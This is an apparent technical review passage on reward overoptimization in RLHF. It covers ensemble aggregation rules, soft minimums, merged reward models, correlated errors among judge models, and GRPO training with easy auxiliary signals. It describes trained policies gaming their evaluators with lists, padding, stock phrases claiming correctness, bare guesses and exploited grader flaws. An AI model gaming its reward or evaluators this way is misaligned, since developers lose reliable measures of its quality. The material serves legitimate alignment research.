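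Coste and colleagues tested the aggregation rules the way Gao and colleagues had tested single reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human judges disagree roughly that often.

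In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. With clean labels, all three aggregation rules, including the plain mean, avoided overoptimization. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually declined with the mean but not with the other two rules.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

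Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew by about 150% under the mean but only about 20% under the variance rule. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was drifting towards responses that some members scored too highly and others did not. The models were small and another reward model stood in for the true reward, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but this mechanism does not obviously depend on model size.

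### A soft minimum

The three rules turn out to be close relatives. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula, without running any training experiments. They imagine an adversary who tries to make a response look bad by shifting weight between the members. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights $q_i$ and the equal ones. The response's reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

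$$\min_q \; \sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log(K q_i).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, gives weights proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$, so low scores count for most. Substituting these weights back in leaves

$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

This is a concave soft minimum. When β is very large, the penalty for shifting weight is too high for the adversary to move any, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands to $\bar r - \sigma^2/2\beta$ plus further terms, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The further terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution, and in that case the variance rule is the soft minimum with $c = 1/2\beta$.

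Suppose five members all give an ordinary response a score of 2, so every rule returns 2. The table shows what each rule returns with β = 1 if one member gives −1 instead, or if a trick raises one member's score to 7.

| Rule | (2, 2, 2, 2, −1) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Soft minimum | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Variance rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 2.00 |

For the first response, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the member that gave −1. The weighted average is then −0.50, and the penalty for shifting the weight adds 0.93, so the soft minimum is 0.43. It would be 1.32 with β = 10 and −0.84 with β = 0.1.

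The variance rule in the table estimates the variance by dividing by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do. Dividing by K, as in the original rule, would give 0.68 and 1.00. With either divisor, the trick in the last column lowers the reward under the variance rule, while the other rules give it a large gain, a small gain or none. The variance rule would also lower the reward for a response that one perceptive member rightly rated far higher than the other members did.

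Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, λ, so that developers would not need to tune $c$. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this would make $c$ equal to 50, but they used 0.1 when they tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. The theory assumes that the spread of the scores is an accurate measure of doubt. It is not, and choosing $c$ freely may compensate for the inaccuracy.

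### The same curve for a different reason

The soft minimum of a set of scores is the logarithm of a power mean, with exponent p = −1/β, taken after replacing each score $r$ with $e^r$. As β grows, this power mean approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the plain average of the original scores. At β = 1 it is the harmonic mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the minimum.

In training with a KL penalty of strength λ, a reward of $r$ multiplies a response's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If β = λ, the soft minimum multiplies that probability by the harmonic mean of the factors that the members would each apply alone. For the scores (2, 2, 2, 2, −1) and λ = 1, four of those factors are 7.4 and one is 0.37. Their harmonic mean is 1.5, while averaging the scores would give a factor of 4.1.

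This limits how much a trick can gain by fooling part of an ensemble. Suppose all K members start with the same score and the trick raises k of the scores without limit. The response's factor grows by at most $K/(K-k)$. Fooling one member in five makes the response at most 1.25 times as likely relative to others, and fooling four makes it at most five times as likely. Weakening the KL penalty does not raise this limit as long as β stays equal to λ, but the log-sigmoid's ceiling of $2^{1/\lambda}$ rises quickly as λ falls.

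The limit is looser when the inflated score is the one that was keeping the aggregate low. For example, inflating the −1 in (2, 2, 2, 2, −1) could make the response six times as likely. The limit disappears if the same trick inflates all five members' scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement reveals only the errors that members do not share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that members of real ensembles do share some errors.

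The formulas match, but the reasons for using them differ. People take a geometric mean of health and income because they think one cannot fully replace the other, and better statistics would not change that. Conservative aggregation of an ensemble is a response to doubt about a single quantity, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If every member became accurate, their scores would agree and all the aggregation rules would give the same reward. A developer can also drop a member that turns out to be faulty, but dropping safety because its score is low would defeat the purpose of measuring it.

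Uncertainty about the reward also does not by itself require a pessimistic aggregate. Hahami and colleagues treat the probability that a response is optimal as growing exponentially with its true reward, then average over the possible rewards. This gives the mirror image of the pessimistic formula, $\beta \log$ of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is never below the mean. For rewards of (2, 2, 2, 2, −1) with β = 1, the result is 1.79, so uncertainty raises the reward above the mean of 1.40. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimization selects for high scores, and the highest scores are disproportionately overestimates.

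### Caution without an ensemble of reward models

Training several reward models is expensive, and Yu, Wu and Block argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that most organizations train only one per domain. Their method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The prediction tends to be poor on an unusual response, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the response's score.

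They tested this with best-of-n on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training the second network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
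| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% at a smaller n and then fell, while accuracy with the reward model and penalty combined stayed within 1.5 points of its own peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

On the two other tests, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. This shows how badly the reward model did on unfamiliar problems, but also means that much of the benefit of caution there came from relying less on the reward model. Even on GSM8K, the best mixture Yu and colleagues tried gave the penalty 80% of the weight.

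Another option is to divide by the uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

$$\frac{\text{estimated value}}{1 + \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}},$$

where λ is now the strength of the discount, and the uncertainty combines disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a grid world with three "trap" squares that offered a misleading reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. In an ablation, an agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty without discounting for them went on visiting the trap almost as often as before.

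The test favored the method because one simulated annotator was designed to give the traps erratic rewards, so disagreement directly indicated where they were. Division also has a flaw for reward models, whose scores can be negative. If a response has an estimated value of −2 and uncertainty makes the denominator 2, its score rises to −1, which makes a bad response look better. Subtracting a penalty avoids this and does not depend on where zero is on the reward scale.

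Ensembles can also work without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy directly to people's comparisons of responses, and it too can overoptimize. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, apart from a correction that makes the policies comparable.

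Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The minimum for each answer is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The second answer, which was fairly likely under both policies, now has the highest probability, although it was not the most likely answer under either.

In experiments with several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while the ensemble's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs, the ensemble's win rates were 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two other methods for preventing overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

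Barla and colleagues also prove that, when prompts and responses are few enough to list, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover a good policy's responses rather than every possible response. The proof requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. For one prompt with 1,000 possible responses and 95% confidence, it requires 59, whereas two or three worked best for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Adding more made two of the models perform worse because each member then learned from less data.

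### Merging the models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models themselves rather than their scores. It fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with slightly different settings, then takes the mean of each parameter across the copies. The result is one reward model, so scoring a response takes no more compute than usual. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but it works here because the copies share the same pretraining and their parameters stay close together.

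The merged model approximates the average score, but it also plays down the quirks of individual copies, as the cautious rules do, and does so inside the model. In a simplified setting, Ramé and colleagues show that if each copy learns to use some feature of the text with probability p, the feature has weight p in an average of the copies' scores and weight p² in the merged model. If nine copies in ten learn one feature and one in ten learns another, the first has nine times the weight of the second when developers average scores, and 81 times when they merge the copies.

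On a summarization task, a policy trained with six merged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a larger language model. Merging two models also worked better than averaging the scores of two. Merging ten delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise peak quality.

Merging reward models discards their disagreement, so a developer can no longer penalize it or take the minimum score. It also preserves any bias the models share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on a summary's length.

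### The costs of caution

Reward models will probably disagree more about a good but unusual response than about a routine one. With $c = ½$, if the unusual response is one point better, the variance rule still ranks it lower when its variance is more than two points higher. Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep all selected responses close to the model's usual output because these methods block better answers that are slightly unusual, but their own penalty could do the same. The tests would not reveal much of this effect, because correct solutions to school mathematics problems tend to look alike.

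Caution early in training, such as a strong KL penalty, might even make later gaming worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with DPO at three strengths of KL penalty, then optimized each version against the mean score of three reward models. Their measure of gaming damage rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. But even if the penalty had no effect, three runs would fall in this order one time in six. They suggest that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, though the variety they measured after DPO was nearly the same in all three versions.

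The variance rule also needs a good estimate of the variance, which a handful of members cannot provide. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Optimization can exploit this error. With five members, about one response in 57 will appear to have less than a tenth of its true variance, so a search through hundreds of responses will find several on which the members agree by luck. The soft minimum avoids estimating the variance but reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small. The variance rule reacts even more strongly in that case. With β = 0.1, it gives the scores (2, 2, 2, 2, −1) a reward of −7.6, far below the lowest score.

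Taking the minimum lets one faulty member determine the result. A response that one member scores at −1 loses to one that all five score at 0, however high the other four scores are and even if the −1 is a mistake. Training then rewards only improvements to the faulty member's score. Adding members also tends to lower the minimum. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value with five members and 1.54 with ten.

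A member can also give the lowest score for reasons unrelated to the response. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one member may score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do. That member may then set the minimum for every response, in which case the ensemble will behave like a single reward model on that prompt. Afrin and Shihab note that putting the members on a common scale across the whole dataset does not automatically remove such differences. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt, as with the log-sigmoid, would remove them.

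## Errors that all the signals share

Conservative aggregation gives little credit for a high score from only one member of an ensemble. It gives no protection at all against a response that inflates every member's score equally. Suppose K reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and a trick adds c to each. The mean and the minimum both rise by c. The gaps between the scores stay the same, so their variance doesn't change and the variance rule rises by c too. So does the soft minimum, because a factor of $e^{-c/\beta}$ comes out of the sum:

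$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-(r_i + c)/\beta}\right) = c - \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

If training ran to completion with a KL penalty of strength λ, the trick would multiply the response's probability relative to other responses by $e^{c/\lambda}$ under all four rules.

The power means between the arithmetic mean and the minimum do worse. If the scores are positive and unequal, adding c to each raises these means by more than c, because the lowest score has the most influence and gets the same boost as the others. The table shows the effect of a trick that adds 0.1 to every score in the profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.8).

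| Rule | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A saturating transformation still caps the reward, no matter how many scores a trick inflates. The other rules help only to the extent that the signals make different mistakes.

### Varying the pretraining

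Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied reward models share fewer mistakes. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. Some of their five-member ensembles combined different pretraining runs, while others varied only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues had done.

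The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more under optimization. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than the average summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave 89% of that gain, and those from other runs gave 76%. Models with the same pretraining therefore missed about half of the inflation that differently pretrained models detected.

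The next table gives best-of-n win rates against the starting model, using the 3-billion-parameter reward models. A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, decided which response won each comparison.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Helpful answers, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
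| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varied pretraining helped on both tasks, while taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. These are the larger model's scores for helpful answers after training against the smallest reward models, with the ensembles' scores averaged.

| KL penalty λ | Single reward model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
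|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Pretraining the ensemble's reward models differently let the policy move further before quality fell, but did not prevent the fall. With larger reward models, these ensembles showed no fall. However, a separate language model not trained on the same preferences detected more gaming than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same data can evidently share the errors it is supposed to detect.

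Several kinds of gaming persisted in every ensemble. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Ensembles barely helped on that task, since every member rewarded the same strategy.

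People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, so the reward models had learned a real pattern and optimization had exaggerated it. Lists, however, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the preferences gave no obvious reason to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training examples that separate good answers from bad ones, but poorly far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

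### Four model families, one trick

Later work found that evaluators from different companies can also fail together. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the GSM8K word problems without using the correct answers. They asked an evaluator model whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the Qwen model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

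They then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. This average is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the four probabilities, so the reward was concave and could never exceed zero, and a low probability from one evaluator could pull it down sharply. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found empty phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. The training objective had no KL penalty, which made a collapse more likely than in ordinary RLHF, but the result is still unusually direct evidence that a concave rule can fail when evaluators share errors.

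*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak judge of rubric criteria, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. It counts a mistake when a judge credits a criterion that three frontier models from different companies all reject. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Overall, 36% came from accepting part of a criterion with several requirements, 35% from crediting something the answer left unstated, and 29% from accepting only loosely related content. This is only suggestive evidence of shared errors, because both judges are OpenAI models and two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different answers.

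### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps when errors are correlated. Suppose each of K judges makes an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right).$$

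With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6σ². Independent judges would need only 1.67 members to do as well, since K correlated judges are worth

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As K grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges is worth more than two.

| Correlation | 5 judges | 20 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
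| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

More optimistic results depend on the signals having no shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of K reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose errors average to zero for every response. If every reward model instead overrated lists by the same amount, adding more of them would bring the policy closer to the best policy for a reward that overrates lists.

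### Why disagreement misses shared errors

If the judges have no constant differences on a prompt, the expected variance among their scores for a response is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,(1-\rho).$$

For five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4σ², which is the part of each judge's error variance that averaging removes. At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92σ². A penalty for disagreement therefore shrinks as the judges' errors become more correlated, even though averaging then leaves more of the error in place.

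Adding more judges or using a different formula cannot correct an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give a response a score of 8. Its true quality might be 8, or it might be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores must give the same reward. Afrin and Shihab prove this for the general case by adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

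### What search does with the remaining error

Selecting the highest-scoring response favors responses that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that with n candidates, the selected response's average score exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

in expectation, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The proof requires the mean error to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the bound is 2.63 for one judge, 2.04 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.86 for an unlimited number. Five independent judges would bring it down to 1.18.

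The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 32 to 1,024 raises it by only 41%. But it applies only if the search is through a fixed kind of response, or if the judges' errors stay well behaved as the search adapts. Training can move a policy to responses on which the judges make new and larger errors, which the bound doesn't cover.

Estimating v is difficult because nobody observes true quality. Researchers often use a stronger judge's score in its place, but whenever the stronger judge is wrong, all the other judges appear to share an error in the opposite direction. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two reference scores, which they call anchors. They compute the judges' errors against each anchor separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. The anchors' mistakes cancel out if they are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes.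 In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy anchor and 0.623 with two.

Independent anchors are hard to find. Two reward models from different families might have served as anchors, but their rank correlation on open-ended prompts was −0.21, meaning they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. An anchor can also share the judges' weakness. If it overrates lists as much as the judges do, the estimate leaves out that shared error.

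Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families, using a Llama reward model as a proxy for true quality. The panels selected from 32 responses by each of two small language models. Four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using a panel instead of a single reward model reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

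They then used GSM8K, where they could check answers exactly. Five judges chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. The mean selected a correct solution 10.0% of the time, and the minimum and a disagreement penalty both did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. A perfect selector would have succeeded about 37% of the time, so the two cautious rules clearly did not close the gap. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the test could easily have missed modest differences between rules.

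### Correlated mistakes across companies

Evidence from much larger sets of models suggests that highly correlated errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture.

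*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. A policy trained against a similar model may therefore start out with mistakes that its judge will accept.

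*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective judges to nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini.

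Forecasting errors may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three worth 1.18 independent forecasters. It puts the typical correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies measure errors on fixed questions, mostly by models weaker than today's. They don't show what happens when a policy is optimized against the judges. Optimization could find the rare responses that every judge overrates, even if the judges' errors are only weakly correlated on average.

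### Making errors less alike

Using different base models helps, as the pretraining experiments showed, but choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the panel fell from the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Reducing the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but nobody has a reliable way to do this. Goel and colleagues found early signs that even a substantially different architecture may not be enough.

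When the shared error comes from the preferences, as it did with the longer summaries, training the signals on different data should help. Comparisons made by other people, or comparisons of responses written late in training, might not contain the same error. Late responses matter most because they contain the tricks the policy has learned, which the original data may not cover.

A different kind of check, such as a program that compares an answer with the correct one, is more promising because confident phrasing does not affect it. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, and accuracy remained stable through extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Why so few were enough is unclear, since a trick could still earn reward on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard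 of correctness. The evaluator seems to have been the policy itself, which changes during training, so the result may not hold for a frozen evaluator.

Exact checks exist only for some tasks, and even they can miss errors. A software test, for example, can leave out a case. For open-ended answers, people are the main alternative. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favors people because the human majority's answer was defined as correct, so a mistake made by most people did not count as a mistake. If people prefer longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices will also learn that preference. A human check is more independent if the reviewer has a different task, such as looking up the facts in a summary rather than choosing the better-written summary.

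## When one reward is easier to earn than the others

Training on several reward signals can produce a bad policy when one is much easier to earn than the others, even if every signal is accurate. This happened in the two-signal model, but the optimizer there had a budget of effort, which a policy in training does not have. Li and colleagues show how the difference in difficulty affects the policy through the training algorithm, and prove that a large class of aggregation rules, including many concave ones, leads the policy to the easy signal.

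### How GRPO compares responses

Their analysis concerns GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which judges each response against the others in its group. Response i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's combined reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

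When the rewards in a group take only two values, the size of the gap between them cancels out of the advantage, as the earlier example of a trick showed. If K of the n responses get the higher reward, each of those K has an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, so a single success among eight responses always has an advantage of 2.65.

### A hard signal and an easy one

In the model, a policy answers a prompt with one of three kinds of response. There are two pass/fail signals, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. One kind of response fails both. The other two work as follows:

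- The *easy* response always passes the auxiliary signal, and it also passes the primary signal with probability η. A bare guess at a mathematics problem is an example.
- The *hard* response passes both signals with probability η. Otherwise, it passes only the primary signal with probability ρ and fails both with probability 1 − ρ. A worked solution is an example.

So η measures how compatible the signals are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't pass both. If $f(1,0)$ is the reward for passing only the primary signal, and so on, the average rewards are

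$$\text{easy: } \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta) f(0,1),$$

$$\text{hard: } \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta)\big[\rho f(1,0) + (1-\rho) f(0,0)\big].$$

A rule is symmetric if swapping the signals leaves the reward unchanged, which makes $f(0,1)$ equal to $f(1,0)$. Subtracting the second line from the first then gives the easy response's lead:

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big).$$

The easy response leads whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives some credit for a single success. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard response passes the primary signal 91% of the time, yet the plain average scores it 0.505 and the easy one 0.55. Curvature changes the size of this lead but doesn't reverse it. Taking the square root of the average widens the lead from 0.045 to 0.064, and a power mean with p = 0.5 narrows it to 0.023.

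Li and colleagues prove that under any such rule that also never lowers the reward when a signal improves, GRPO drives the probability of the easy response to 1 from any starting policy. The proof tracks the average update and ignores sampling noise. A concave transformation of a pass/fail signal only changes its weight, so the sum of the two transformed signals meets the theorem's conditions if both go through the same increasing transformation. If the transformations differ, the signals are weighted unequally, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

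The theorem describes where training ends up, but a real training run might stop long before it gets there. In one calculation with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the hard response started out 19 times as likely as the easy one, and GRPO needed a million updates to make the easy response 99% likely.

Convergence on the easy response is also not always gaming, since the easy response would be better if brevity mattered as much as correctness. If true quality is a weighted sum of the two signals, the hard response is better only if ρ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, and the probabilities in the example above, true quality is 0.83 for the hard response and 0.19 for the easy one.

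### What happened to language models

To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on difficult math problems with two auxiliary signals. One rewarded responses under 200 tokens. The other imitated a flaw in a grading program by rewarding any final answer below zero. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four responses was correct. Under gating, a response gets auxiliary credit only if its answer is correct.

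| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the brevity signal was included in the average, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, a guessed answer with no working. The 4B model's responses averaged 310 tokens when it trained on correctness alone and 175 with gating. With the negative-answer signal, averaging led both models to give negative answers almost every time.

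Programming tasks gave similar results. One auxiliary signal rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, and another rewarded programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. For the 4B model, training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.593. Averaging the rewards cut this to 0.350 with the first signal and 0.108 with the second, while gating kept it at 0.595 and 0.585. The 1.7B model scored 0.325 with correctness alone and, in the same order, 0.096 and 0.000 with averaging and 0.355 and 0.335 with gating.

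For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the average of correctness and negative answers did as well as one trained on correctness alone, so a developer who stopped during that time would have seen no problem. Its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the model trained on correctness alone.

Some models did better, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to fit its reasoning into the 128 tokens allowed in the brevity setting. Its accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62 with the average and the minimum, not far below the 0.627 with gating. All three were well below the 0.766 it reached with correctness as the only reward.

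Li and colleagues also tried the log-sigmoid transformation. In their version, each pass/fail signal becomes −0.13 or −2.13, so the possible totals are evenly spaced, as in a plain sum. GRPO therefore computes the same advantages for both, and the trained models did about as badly. We can't infer much from this about graded reward-model scores, for which the transformation's curvature can make a real difference.

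The researchers designed the auxiliary signals to be easy to exploit, and every signal was pass/fail. The experiments therefore show that combining signals can cause this failure, but not how often it happens with the signals developers normally use. Most runs also had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one to the average, a strength of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse and a strength of 1 prevented nearly all learning, but they tested no values in between.

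### Why the minimum failed too

The theorem does not cover the minimum, because under the minimum a response that passes only one signal earns nothing. In the model, the easy and hard responses then have the same average reward. When the signals are pass/fail, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the product give the same rewards as the minimum, so these experiments also test those rules.

In the negative-answer setting, a response could earn a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. With so little to learn from, the 1.7B model stalled at 0.387. The 4B model gave negative answers 76% of the time and got almost everything wrong, probably because guessing a negative number sometimes earned a reward on that 5% and couldn't lower the reward on the other problems, where every response scored zero.

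The brevity results need a different explanation. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and short. Its usual long solutions scored zero even when they were correct. The policy trained on the minimum eventually passed both signals 20.5% of the time with bare guesses, so guessing could earn far more.

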